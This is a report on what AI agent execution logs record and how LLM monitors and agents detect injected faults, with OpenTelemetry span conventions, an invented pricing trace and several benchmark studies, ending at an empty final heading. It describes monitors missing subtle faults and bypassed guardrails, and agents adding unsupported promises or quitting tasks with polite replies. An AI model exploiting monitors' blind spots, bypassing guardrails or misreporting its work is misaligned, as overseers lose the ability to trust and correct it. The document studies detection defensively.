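# Execution logs as evidence: which faults in AI agent systems they reveal, and how agents and monitors read them

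## What an execution log records and what counts as a fault

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools. It may search a database, run code, send a message or place an order, and it chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out these calls and records them in chronological order in the execution log. When an agent gives a wrong answer or breaks a rule, the final output rarely shows why, so engineers read the log. Sometimes they use another language model to diagnose the problem from the log.

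How much an agent or a monitor can learn from an execution log depends on which events the log records. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of such logs in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that even a detailed log does not necessarily contain sufficient evidence. A log can list every call to the millisecond but omit the one value that was wrong, or it can include that value in a form that looks exactly like a correct one.

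### The agent's loop and its record

A language model alone only produces text. To let it act, the harness sends it a list of messages (the instructions and the user's request) and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request for a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness runs any requested tool, appends the result to the list and calls the model again with the longer list. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool or the harness ends the run. Most existing agents follow a version of this loop called ReAct, according to *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers run and repair agent systems.

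OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software emits. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes a sample message history of one turn, in which the user asks about the weather in Paris. The model's reply contains only a request to call `get_weather` with the location "Paris", along with an identifier for the request. The next message comes from the tool and contains the same identifier and the result, "rainy, 57°F". The next time the model is called, it receives all of these messages and writes a sentence about rain.

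The log records that exchange as a model call, a tool call, and a second model call. The weather report appears twice, first as the tool's output and then in the input to the second model call. Unless the harness trims the list, the report will also be in the input to every later model call, so a wrong value that enters once stays in the model's input for the rest of the run.

### Traces and spans

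The oldest kind of log is a series of timestamped lines. According to OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, these lines usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from. A trace adds this context by recording each operation in a run as a span and nesting the spans, so a reader can see which operation started which.

According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, its own identifier, and a trace identifier shared by every span in the run. A parent identifier points to the span above it; the root span, at the top, has none. Start and end times give the duration. Attributes are key-value pairs that describe the operation, and events are timestamped notes about single moments within it. A span can also link to a span in a different trace, which helps when one run queues a job and another executes it later.

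Each span also has a status of Unset, Error or Ok. Unset is the default and means that the operation finished without an error. Ok means that a developer explicitly marked the operation as successful. Developers rarely do this, so most successful operations keep the status Unset.

According to OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors*, a span should get the status Error when its operation throws an exception or returns an error in some other way, such as an error code. If the operation ends without any error, the status must stay Unset. A "404 Not Found" is an error if the page was supposed to exist, but not if the program was only checking whether it did. When an operation retries or handles an error and then completes gracefully, its span should not record the error. A span can also hold an exception among its events while its status stays Ok or Unset, as OpenTelemetry's *Dude, where's my error?*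 explains, so a search by status alone will miss the exception.

For agents, OpenTelemetry adds names and fields specific to the loop. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span, which covers a call to an agent and can serve as the root. Beneath it, a `chat` span covers one model call and an `execute_tool` span covers one tool call. The `chat` span has separate fields for the model the program requested and the model that responded, since the two can differ. It should also give the token counts and the reason the model stopped: `stop` for a finished reply, `length` for one that hit a limit. The `execute_tool` span should give the tool's name and the call's identifier. If any of these operations ends in an error, its span must include the field `error.type`, with a value such as `timeout` or `500`.

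In OpenTelemetry, messages, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in fields. OpenTelemetry advises against recording model inputs and outputs by default because they are large and often sensitive. A developer who wants them can put them on the spans, which suits testing, or keep them in separate storage with its own access controls and put a reference on the span, which suits production. With default settings, a log shows that a tool ran, how long it took and whether it raised an error, but not what it returned.

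Wang and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare logging methods in their survey of agent logs. They count a method as recording inputs and results only if it keeps their content; identifiers, timestamps and status do not qualify. They separately list reasoning, which is the plans or rationales the agent writes out, and permissions, which are what the agent had authority to do. A log may hold any of these without the others.

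Field names may still change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice, the conventions for agents and model calls have the status "Development" and have moved to their own repository. Renaming the fields would not affect the split between a call's metadata and its content.

### Fault, error and failure

OpenTelemetry, like everyday speech, uses "error" for nearly anything that goes wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the more precise vocabulary used in the engineering of dependable systems. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a failure is the event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to judge which of the many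 conditions behind a wrong state to call the fault.

In an agent, the fault might be a broken tool, an ambiguous instruction or a bad inference by the model. The error is the incorrect state that the fault produces, such as a wrong figure in the message list or a damaged file. A failure occurs when the user receives the wrong answer or the agent violates a rule. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, the agent may not need the wrong figure, or a later step may overwrite it. A fault can also lie dormant for months until some input activates it.

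Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Avižienis and his co-authors describe a chain in which one component's failure becomes an external fault for the component that relies on it. For example, when a price database returns a wrong price, that is a failure of the database but an external fault for the agent that queried it, and it may cause the agent to fail too.

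The taxonomy also separates detected errors, which are indicated by an error message or signal, from latent errors, which are present without one. A failure of the whole service is "signaled" if the system warns its users and "unsignaled" if it does not. The detecting mechanism can also fail, either by missing a failure or by raising a false alarm.

An overt fault leaves an explicit signal in the log, such as an error message or an Error status. A subtle fault leaves a well-formed record, so a reader can detect it only from the record's content or by comparing the record with something else. Papers on agents also call overt faults "loud" or "explicit", and subtle ones "quiet", "silent" or "implicit".

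The harness partly determines whether a fault is overt or subtle. For example, if a tool's wrapper catches a timeout and returns an empty list, the log records a normal result instead of an error, which makes the fault subtle.

In this report, a "silent failure" is a failure whose signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. An overt fault can also lead to a silent failure if the error message sits in a file that nobody opens. Avižienis and colleagues use the term differently, for a system that delivers no service at all, such as a server that stops sending messages.

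Even before agents, software could run without interruption and still do the wrong thing. OpenTelemetry's primer gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put black shoes in the cart when the customer clicks on them. The problem is greater with agents because so much of their output is free text or code that no simple rule can check. The survey of agent operations by Wang and colleagues gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a software build can finish but the resulting project can still have bugs or lack a function the user asked for.

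The definitions alone do not establish that agents and monitors will catch overt faults and miss subtle ones, though this is plausible. A model can fail to act on a clearly visible error message, and an attentive reader can notice that a price is absurd.

### An invented trace with two faults

The following trace is invented. A customer asks a furniture dealer's sales agent what 40 chairs would cost with delivery. The dealer raised the chair's price from €118 to €131 this morning, but the price tool still reads yesterday's copy of the price list. The delivery service is down. Times are in seconds from the start of the run. The last column is included only because the developer opted in to recording content.

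| Span | Parent | Time | Status | `error.type` | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoke_agent` sales | none | 0.0–37.6 | Unset | | Request: 40 chairs, model CH-220, with delivery |
| 2. `chat` | 1 | 0.0–2.1 | Unset | | Requests `get_price` for CH-220 |
| 3. `execute_tool` get_price | 1 | 2.1–2.4 | Unset | | Item CH-220, price 118.00, currency EUR |
| 4. `chat` | 1 | 2.4–4.3 | Unset | | Requests `get_delivery_fee` for 40 chairs |
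| 5. `execute_tool` get_delivery_fee | 1 | 4.3–34.3 | Error | `timeout` | No result |
| 6. `chat` | 1 | 34.3–37.6 | Unset | | "The chairs cost €4,720. I could not obtain the delivery fee." |

Several fields show the timeout. Span 5 has the status Error, the error type `timeout` and no result. It lasted exactly 30 seconds, presumably the harness's limit, while no other call took more than four. All of these signs except the missing result remain visible on default settings, and a search for spans with the status Error would find span 5 among many thousands. But the root span's status stays Unset because the agent handled the timeout and finished its run, so someone who checks only root spans would miss the fault.

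No field shows that the price is stale. Span 3 has the status Unset, as OpenTelemetry's rule requires, because the tool threw no exception and returned no error code. The agent called the right tool for the right item, and the tool promptly returned a number and a currency in the correct format, so a program that validates the format would accept the result. The rest of the trace is also consistent with the price, since 40 times €118 is €4,720.

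Finding the fault requires information from outside the trace, such as today's price list or a reference run, meaning a run of the same task without the fault. A lookup in the old copy may be slightly faster than a live one, so a person with hundreds of earlier durations might grow suspicious, but those durations also come from outside the trace. The recorded content would have held a clue if the tool had returned the date of the price along with the price. On default settings, the log would not contain the figure €118 at all, so even an investigator with the price list would have nothing to check against it.

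In the 2004 terminology of Avižienis and colleagues, the outdated copy is a fault that lay dormant until a customer asked about that chair. The error is the €118 in the message list, and then the €4,720. The failure occurs at span 6, when the customer receives a quotation that is €520 too low. The dead delivery service also led to an error, the missing fee, but this error was detected. The agent mentions the gap in its answer, which amounts to what Avižienis and colleagues call signaling a degraded mode of service. The fault with the conspicuous record therefore only made a customer wait half a minute and ask a follow-up question, while the outdated copy cost the dealer money. Because the case is invented, it cannot show how often this happens.

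### Three readers of the log

Wang and colleagues divide the maintenance of agent systems into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localization and resolution. Different readers do these jobs, and they work from different logs.

The agent reads the message list during its own run. This list overlaps with the trace but lacks most of its fields. After the timeout in span 5, the model receives whatever text the harness passes on, which might be "request timed out" or something vaguer. It doesn't see span statuses or durations unless the harness includes them. The agent's advantage is that it can still act, by repeating the call, trying a different tool or telling the user. That advantage is small for the stale price, because calling `get_price` again would return the same €118.

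A person or a second agent may read the log afterwards to make a diagnosis. This reader usually knows that something went wrong and can see the whole run, including how it ended. The task is localization, which means naming the component or step responsible. Suppose the dealer's accountant makes the comparison that the trace lacked and notices, after the customer has received the quotation, that it is €520 short. The diagnostician can then follow the figure back from span 6 to span 3 and examine the tool behind it.

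A monitor operates outside the run and reads the log during the run or shortly after, typically across many runs. Its job is detection, which means noticing faults without a prior report that anything is wrong. Every alarm takes up someone's attention, so the monitor's false alarm rate (the share of fault-free cases that it reports as faulty) matters as much as the faults it finds. It may receive only metadata. A monitor that alerts on `error.type` would report span 5 but not span 3. To catch the stale price, it would need the contents of the tool results and access to the current price list.

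## Which faults a finished trace reveals

Two kinds of research help show how many faults leave recognizable evidence in a finished trace. Studies of bug reports show which faults developers run into. In fault injection, researchers deliberately cause a known fault, so they can see what evidence it leaves and check whether a reader recognizes it.

### The faults that developers report

For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for open-source AI agent projects active in June 2025. They kept 40 Python projects with more than 1,000 stars and at least 30 issues each. They collected closed bug reports and merged code changes from these projects, and narrowed them to 19,947 items with keyword searches and other filters. They checked a sample of 68 by hand and found that about a third had nothing to do with a fault. They then used a language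 model, GPT-4.1, to remove feature requests, user mistakes and stale reports, which left 13,602 documented faults.

GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on only 83% of the test items, so some of the 13,602 are probably not faults. The researchers also didn't analyse all of them. They read 385, drawn at random so that each type of project kept its share: 234 came from frameworks for building agents, and the rest from libraries, tools and finished applications. Two researchers worked through these in batches of 25 and built their categories up from what they found. They ended with 34 fault types in four broad classes:

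| Class | Faults | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| System infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Incompatible package versions (the largest category, with installation problems, at 72), poor error handling (47) |
| Agent reasoning and control | 86 | Calls that no longer match a model provider's interface, loops that do not end |
| Context and memory | 67 | Inputs that the software parses or validates wrongly (59) |
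| Tools and integration | 62 | Wrong arguments, missing credentials, bad file paths |

These counts add up to 370 instead of 385, and the paper's counts of symptoms and root causes add up to 352 and 361, so the large differences between categories are more reliable than the small ones. Most of these faults are in the ordinary software around the model, and most of their symptoms are easy to notice. The most common symptoms were data and validation errors (80), runtime errors that halted the workflow (68) and exceptions that no code handled (45). Only 24 of the 352 symptoms were anomalies in the agent's behaviour, such as repeated steps or a forgotten role, which often occur without a crash.

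The study found few subtle faults, but it probably undercounts them by a wide margin because it measures which faults developers find and fix. Nobody files a bug report about a wrong price that nobody catches. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, 122 agreed that the taxonomy broadly matched their experience, but one objected that many of the failures they see involve model output that looks correct but is logically wrong. The sample also includes 60 build and installation errors, many of which would stop an agent from starting and so leave no trace to read.

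In one of the error-handling faults, the data platform MindsDB suppressed errors that a deletion in a database had caused, which made an overt fault subtle.

Even an obvious symptom may not reveal its cause. Runtime errors had several common sources, including failed steps in the agent's loop and failed model calls, and a fault in an early step often showed up as a runtime error in a later one. But 26 of the 28 dependency installation errors came from changes in outside packages, so a developer who sees one knows where to look.

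### Ten faults injected on purpose

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models recognize faults from traces alone. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, uses five applications. One answers questions by querying a database, and the others write books, social media posts, web landing pages and recruitment material. Each has three to five agents, which delegate tasks to one another and call four to nine tools. Every agent runs on the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with random sampling switched off, so that differences between two runs of the same task should come from the fault.

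To inject a fault, the researchers placed an interceptor between an agent and whatever it was calling. The interceptor could delay a response, raise an exception, replace the content, force a call to repeat, redirect a task to the wrong agent, or overrule a guardrail (a check that blocks forbidden requests). The researchers ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten fault types. This produced 275 traces, 25 of them fault-free.

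They then removed every field that would give the fault away and kept the fault's type and location in a separate answer key. An automated audit compared each faulty trace with the fault-free trace of the same input to confirm that the expected sign of the fault was there. If it was missing, they repaired the injection, because dropping such cases would have favoured the easy ones. This approach failed only for delays between agents, because a span for a delegated task includes the other agent's working time, which varies. An added delay of about 15 seconds changed the measured duration by between −3 and +26 seconds.

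Each detector read one trace and returned a ranked list of candidates from eleven options (the ten faults and "no fault"), with a short justification that cited spans. The detectors were four Qwen models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, which the researchers ran themselves, and the far more capable DeepSeek-v4-pro. None had training or worked examples for the task.

### Fitting a trace into the detector's input

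A model can only diagnose a trace that fits into its input. In AgentChaosBench, the median trace was about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the longest was about 638,000. Three of the four Qwen models could not take the full traces.

Zhang and colleagues therefore created a compact view with one line per span. Each line gives the span's identifier, kind, name, status level and duration, the size of its output, the number of identical calls, and the first few words of the output. One span from the book-writing application shrank from 13,802 characters to 245. The view doesn't mark anything as abnormal, because identifying abnormalities is part of the detector's task.

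DeepSeek-v4-pro could read both versions. It ranked the correct fault first in 24.8% of faulty cases with the compact view and 21.6% with the full traces. Its top three included the correct fault in 34.0% of cases with the compact view and 36.0% with the full traces. Overall, the compact view lost little or no accuracy, and it reduced the cost of running all 275 cases from $16.45 to $1.91. Qwen3.5-9B could fit 225 of the full traces into its input, and 40% of its answers on them contained no usable ranking.

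A short preview probably hides some corrupted content. The study reports results by fault type only for the compact view, so DeepSeek's totals could mask a loss on corrupted output.

### What the detectors recognized

The table shows how often a detector reading the compact view ranked the correct fault in its top three. Each fault type has 25 cases, and picking three of the eleven options at random would include the correct one in about seven of them.

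| Injected fault | Mark in the trace | Lowest and highest of five detectors | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | The tool's span has an error status | 23–25 | 24 |
| Timeout between agents | The delegation span records a timeout error | 6–23 | 23 |
| Slow tool | The tool's span includes a delay of about 15 seconds | 0–11 | 11 |
| Slow reply between agents | The delegation span includes the delay and variable other work | 7–13 | 7 |
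| Repeated call ("infinite loop") | At least three calls have the same tool name and input | 2–12 | 2 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | The tool differs from the fault-free run and returns unsuitable data | 0–5 | 3 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | The recipient differs from the fault-free run | 0–10 | 10 |
| Context overflow | An output is more than 1.3 times its size in the fault-free run | 0–8 | 0 |
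| Corrupted tool output | The output differs from the fault-free run | 0–5 | 4 |
| Guardrail bypass | The guardrail records "pass" for a request it should block | 0–1 | 1 |

Top-1 accuracy, the share of faulty cases in which the first guess was right, ranged from 13.6% to 24.8%, against about 9% for random guessing. Many of the correct guesses were for the two faults with an explicit error message. These two faults accounted for 47 of the 85 cases in which DeepSeek-v4-pro had the correct fault among its top three guesses. For the other eight fault types, its top three included the correct fault in 38 of 200 cases, or 19%, which is worse than the 27% expected from three random picks.

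A score below chance means that a detector systematically chose other answers over the correct one. For guardrail bypass, it usually chose "no fault". The larger models were good at recognizing fault-free runs. Qwen3-14B recognized 24 of the 25 and DeepSeek-v4-pro 22, while the smallest model recognized one. The smallest model had the best score on context overflow, with 8 of 25, but only because it also gave that answer in many unrelated cases.

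Naming a fault is harder than noticing one, and a detector that noticed a delay but called it a timeout would get no credit in the top-1 score. These figures therefore underestimate how often the detectors noticed that something was wrong. The detectors also had trouble locating faults. In the 225 cases with a definite location, their first choice of component was correct 20% to 31% of the time, and one of their first three choices was correct 27% to 45% of the time. The best detector got both the fault type and the component right in only 22% of cases.

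### Adding a fault-free run

Several of the marks in the table are visible only when the faulty trace is compared with a fault-free one. To test whether this comparison helps, Zhang and colleagues gave detectors both traces for the same input and told them which was fault-free. They reported results for three Qwen models. A fourth, Qwen3.5-9B, ran out of space for its answer on more than half of these double-length inputs.

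The reference run raised top-3 recall, the share of cases with the correct fault in the top three, by 3.9 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 4.9 for the 4-billion and 10.7 for the 14-billion. The gains were concentrated in a few fault types. With Qwen3-14B, recall rose by 55 points for context overflow and 35 for slow tools. In both faults, a number is too large, and a single trace doesn't show what it should have been. In an application that writes books, for example, a long tool result is unremarkable until it is compared with the same tool's result from a normal run.

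For corrupted output, recall fell by 5 to 15 points. The researchers attribute this to the lack of any consistent difference between plausible but wrong outputs and correct ones that the detectors could use as a sign of corruption. Two plausible passages of text can't be compared on a scale the way sizes or durations can, and they may differ for harmless reasons. The drop may also be noise, since it amounts to at most four cases, with no more than 25 cases per fault type.

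Recall for guardrail bypass did not improve either, changing by between −5 and 0 points. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guardrail also records "pass" in the reference run when the request is harmless, so a forged "pass" looks the same as a real one. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their definition of the fault, which says that the request violates a policy and the guardrail should have blocked it. If the request was harmless, overruling the guardrail changed nothing, and no reader could tell the traces apart. If the request did violate the policy, a working guardrail would have blocked it in the reference run, and comparing the traces should have revealed the bypass. The score of 0 or 1 in 25 may therefore partly reflect cases with nothing to find, which makes it weak evidence of how well a model would spot a real violation.

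### Grouping faults by the evidence they require

Zhang and colleagues sort their ten faults into four classes by mechanism: availability, performance, control and routing, and data and policy. They conclude that these classes predict difficulty less well than whether a reader can interpret the evidence directly or needs a reference for the expected behaviour. Their paired test suggests splitting the faults that need a reference, because a normal run helps with some and not with others. That gives three groups:

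- **A direct signal.** The trace itself states that something went wrong. Tool failures and timeouts belong here, as does a call that repeats with identical input.
- **A comparison with a normal run.** The recorded value is possible but unusual for this task. Context overflow, delays and misrouted tasks belong here.
- **A policy or fact from outside the trace.** The record would look the same if everything were in order. Guardrail bypass and corrupted output belong here, and so does the furniture dealer's outdated price, which no earlier run of the same tool would have exposed if it read the same old list.

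Which faults a finished trace reveals depends on what the log contains. For example, if the log includes a tool's description and that description rules out a certain use, a reader can recognize a misrouted call without comparing the trace to a normal run.

If this grouping is right, giving a reader the missing policy should make a fault from the last group easy to find. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) comes close to testing this. Mohammadi simulated a customer-support desk with a written procedure that requires, for example, that an agent confirm a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 correct runs. He then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing a single step or the reply, and had LLM judges look for the faults.

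In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run. Some of these faults were refunds issued without an eligibility check, a policy violation that raises no error. A 14-billion-parameter judge that was given the procedure and the full record, and told to check each step, flagged all 200 and none of the correct runs. An 8-billion-parameter judge in the same experiment flagged every correct run. The larger judge was about the same size as the largest Qwen detector in AgentChaosBench, so a lack of model capacity alone doesn't explain the misses there. The comparison is loose, though, because the support desk's runs had only about six scripted steps, while AgentChaosBench traces typically have tens to a few hundred spans.

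Mohammadi also gave the 14-billion-parameter model only the customer's request and the final reply. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the model flagged the faulty run exactly as often as the correct version, since its input was the same. Both rates ranged from 34% to 76%, depending on the fault type. A detection rate means little until one subtracts the rate at which the detector flags matching fault-free runs.

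Another way to supply an outside fact is to have the system write it into the log. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) injects a reference to a valid record that is the wrong one for the task. Every later step succeeds, but a verifier at the end compares the updated record with the expected one and logs the mismatch. This makes a subtle fault overt, and five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, detected the failures in full traces with F1 scores, which penalize both misses and false alarms, of at least 99%. The step where the wrong reference entered was harder to find. The models named it in 34% to 97% of cases with the full trace, and in at most 0.5% with a reduced trace that had event types, statuses and tool calls but no tool results.

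Comparison is also hard to use outside a laboratory, where there is rarely a fault-free run of exactly the same input. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a more realistic version, in which the detector compares a new run with a pool of earlier successful runs. The agent handled simulated airline and retail customers, and most of its failures were omissions, in which it gave up before the task was done and ended with a polite message.

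They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Comparing the text of the runs scored 0.551, and counting the steps did better, at 0.716. Comparing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before each action, reached 0.787, but an ordinary execution log doesn't include these. When the researchers removed every run with a tool error, which took away the overt signals, the activations reached only 0.624. In a related test, the text comparison fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer. An omission resembles ordinary conversation, so comparing it with normal runs reveals little. Checking the final database would show whether the action was taken, but that again relies on information from outside the conversation.

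### Signals in plain view that detectors missed

The grouping describes the evidence needed to detect a fault, but a detector can have that evidence and still miss the fault. Repeated calls are the clearest example. The compact view prints the number of identical calls on the span's line, and Zhang and colleagues had rated this fault easy to find. Yet the best detector put it in its top three in only 12 of 25 cases, and DeepSeek-v4-pro did so in 2.

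One possible reason is that repetition is also common in healthy runs. The applications routinely retry failed calls, and in one run the software polled an event queue 1,591 times with the same input. A detector therefore has to separate the repeat counts that matter from the many that don't. Delays may pose the same difficulty. The extra 15 seconds on a tool call stood out in the audit, which had a normal run for comparison, but there is no obvious threshold for a delay in a trace where some spans legitimately last two minutes. The 35-point improvement with a reference run supports this explanation, and is why delays fit better in the comparison group than among the direct signals.

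In Mohammadi's experiment, the judge that checked every step flagged only 18% of the invented promises that he had added to the agent's replies. The judge had the procedure, which forbids unsupported claims, and the complete record, which contained nothing to support the promises. It discussed the replies but rarely checked them against the earlier steps.

Simple rules might catch some of what the language models missed, but Zhang and colleagues left a rule-based detector to future work. Their audit counted a case as repeated calls only if it had at least three calls with the same tool name and input, so a rule that checks for this would find all 25 cases. Nobody has measured how many healthy runs it would also flag. The developer of AgentTelemetry, an open-source tracing package, claims that its analysis tools detect all eight fault types in a set including retry loops, slow calls and context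 overflow, but gives no false alarm rate.

Rules also miss some faults. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) concludes that the structure of a trace alone does not reliably reveal hidden cycles, in which an agent makes no progress. The repeated calls in AgentChaosBench are a simpler case because their inputs are identical. Rules and models may work best together. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a rule-based checker detected 71% of the faults injected into clinical agents' runs, a majority vote of LLM judges detected 87%, and the two combined detected 97%.

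### How far the benchmark's results carry

AgentChaosBench injects ten types of fault into the agent's surroundings, such as broken tools, delays and misrouted tasks, while keeping the task and the model fixed. It does not cover bad inferences by the model itself, which may be the most common source of plausible wrong answers. Each trace contains only one injected fault, whereas real systems can have several at once. There are 25 cases per fault type, drawn from five applications, so a difference of two or three cases between detectors is too small to show that one is better.

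The range of detectors is also narrow. DeepSeek-v4-pro is the only stronger model, and in Zhu and Pu's experiment it found the origin of the fault in 85% of cases, compared with 97% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Stronger models may therefore score above the published figures on AgentChaosBench. When the researchers repeated the test, DeepSeek's first choice changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy moved by less than a point. A single diagnosis from such a detector therefore deserves little trust, even when its average accuracy is known. Among the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable ranking in a third of cases, which the benchmark counts as wrong answers.

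Injected faults can also make a benchmark misleadingly easy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, propose five conditions that an injected fault should meet:

1. It corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. A simple method cannot find it from traces of how the researchers inserted it.
3. Faulty and fault-free runs are otherwise alike.
4. The label does not depend on any detector's judgement.
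5. People have confirmed that the fault is real.

Their own injected data did not pass. In one set, the edit broke a regular pattern in the links between steps, so a method that looked only for that break found every fault.

AgentChaosBench meets the condition about labels, since they come from the injector. Zhao and colleagues ask for human confirmation, but the benchmark relies on an automated audit instead. It is least likely to meet the condition about leftover traces, because every injected delay is about 15 seconds and the repeated calls use a special argument, chosen to keep the loop from disturbing the rest of the run. The untrained models evidently got little benefit from these regularities, but a detector trained on the benchmark, or a rule tuned to it, could use them to score well without having learned anything about real faults.

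That caution matters because training produces much higher figures. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested conventional machine-learning methods on two labelled sets of 4,275 and 894 trajectories, whose failures included drift, cycles and missing details. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached up to 98% accuracy, and a method that needs fewer labels reached up to 96%. These results suggest that a record can contain usable signs of subtle faults that untrained language models overlook. But accuracy alone doesn't give the false alarm rate, and a team deploying a new agent has few labelled failures to train on.

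## How a working agent reacts to error messages and to wrong values

The detectors in AgentChaosBench read a trace after the run had ended, but a working agent encounters a fault during the run, when it can still respond. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured separately whether an agent notices a fault, whether it changes course, and whether the task still ends as it would have without the fault.

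### Four faults in the middle of a task

The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated environments such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. Each environment keeps its own state, so a script can check what the agent changed. Of 400 candidate tasks, 312 ran locally, had three to ten user turns and came with a known correct sequence of calls. Kraishan drew 24 of these, balanced across environments, and fixed the set before running any trials.

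Each model worked on every task under five conditions, one without a fault and one for each of four injected faults:

- **Timeout.** The call returns a timeout error.
- **Missing tool.** The tool disappears from the agent's tools, and the harness reports it as unavailable.
- **Schema drift.** The call fails with an "unknown argument" error, as if someone had renamed a parameter.
- **Silent corruption.** The call succeeds but returns a wrong value of the right type and shape. A number moves by 20 to 60 percent, for example, or a list loses an element.

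Corruption is the only subtle fault of the four. It changes what the agent reads, but the environment updates as it would after a normal call. Every fault fires once, on the first suitable call at or after a set step, which is half the number of user turns in the task, rounded down. Faults therefore came early, at a median of step 3, in tasks whose reference solutions take a median of seven calls.

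The six models form three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which reasons in writing before it answers, and an "instruct" counterpart, which answers directly. The pairs are Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model ran 240 trials (24 tasks, five conditions and two repetitions), for 1,440 across the six models. The Claude pair then repeated all its trials with an extra line in the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920.

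Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never fired, nearly always because the agent never called the tool that was due to fail, and analysed the remaining 1,694. The exclusions removed more than a quarter of the trials with a missing tool or schema drift, so the agents' choices partly determined which of those trials counted. Timeouts fired in 99% of their trials and corruption in 97%, both at a median of step 2, so the comparison between these two faults is the cleanest in the experiment.

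### Judging whether an agent noticed

Logs have no field that records whether an agent noticed a problem, so Kraishan used an LLM judge to decide whether the agent had treated a tool result as one. The judge read the affected tool call, its result and what the agent said next. Kraishan withheld the trial's condition from the judge.

To check the judge, Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand. The original scheme had three labels, which distinguished agents that ignored an anomaly, acknowledged it, or noticed it and explained it away. Judge and human agreed poorly on these, with a Cohen's kappa of .47. Kappa corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance:

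κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

After Kraishan merged the labels into "treated as a problem" and "not treated as a problem", the two raters agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials both had coded, and kappa rose to .69. Chance agreement was therefore about 55%, since (0.859 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.69.

The judge and the human still disagreed on about one trial in seven, and there was only one human. This level of agreement is good enough for interpreting a 30-point gap between conditions but a weak basis for interpreting a five-point gap. The measure also depends on what the agent writes, so an agent that notices a fault but doesn't mention it is counted as not having noticed.

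### What the agents noticed

| Condition | Trials analysed | Agent treated the result as a problem | End state matched a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 384 | 26.8% (of 306 successful calls) | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Schema drift | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Silent corruption | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

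Agents noticed 91.3% of overt faults, which were timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. The rates for the three faults were within one percentage point of each other, even though the faults require different responses (a retry, a new plan and a corrected call, respectively). When a tool returned a plausible but wrong value, agents noticed 58.8% of the time.

The 58.8% figure probably overstates how often agents catch wrong values, because some of their objections will have nothing to do with the fault. The judge assessed fault-free runs in the same way, at the midpoint of each run. In 306 of these runs, the call at that point had succeeded, but agents still treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of those cases.

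Error messages raised the rate of reported problems by 64.5 percentage points over the baseline, and wrong values raised it by 32.0, about half as much. If a share n of agents really notice the fault, and the others raise an unfounded objection as often as in fault-free runs, the reported rate is n + (1 − n) × 0.268. Solving for n gives a rough estimate of 0.88 for error messages and 0.44 for wrong values, so agents would really notice fewer than half of the wrong values.

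The assumption behind that estimate may not hold exactly. Most corrupted values arrived before the midpoint of the run, which is where the judge assessed the fault-free runs, and some of the 26.8% may be the judge's own mistakes. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at 17.8% to 36.5% for the baseline and 45.7% to 71.2% for wrong values. Still, the baseline clearly shows that 58.8% should not be treated as a detection rate.

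Kraishan expresses the gap between 91.3% and 58.8% as a Cohen's h of 0.80. A plain difference in percentage points can mislead near the ends of the scale. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the misses, while going from 50% to 59% removes fewer than a fifth. Cohen's h allows for this by converting each proportion p into an angle, 2 × arcsin(√p), before subtracting:

- For error messages, √0.913 is 0.956, its arcsine is 1.271 radians, and twice that is 2.543.
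- For wrong values, √0.588 is 0.767, its arcsine is 0.874 radians, and twice that is 1.748.

The difference is 0.795, or 0.80 after rounding. By Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The calculation uses the raw rates and does not adjust for the 26.8% baseline. The gap between wrong values and that baseline has an h of 0.66.

### Noticing, replanning and recovery

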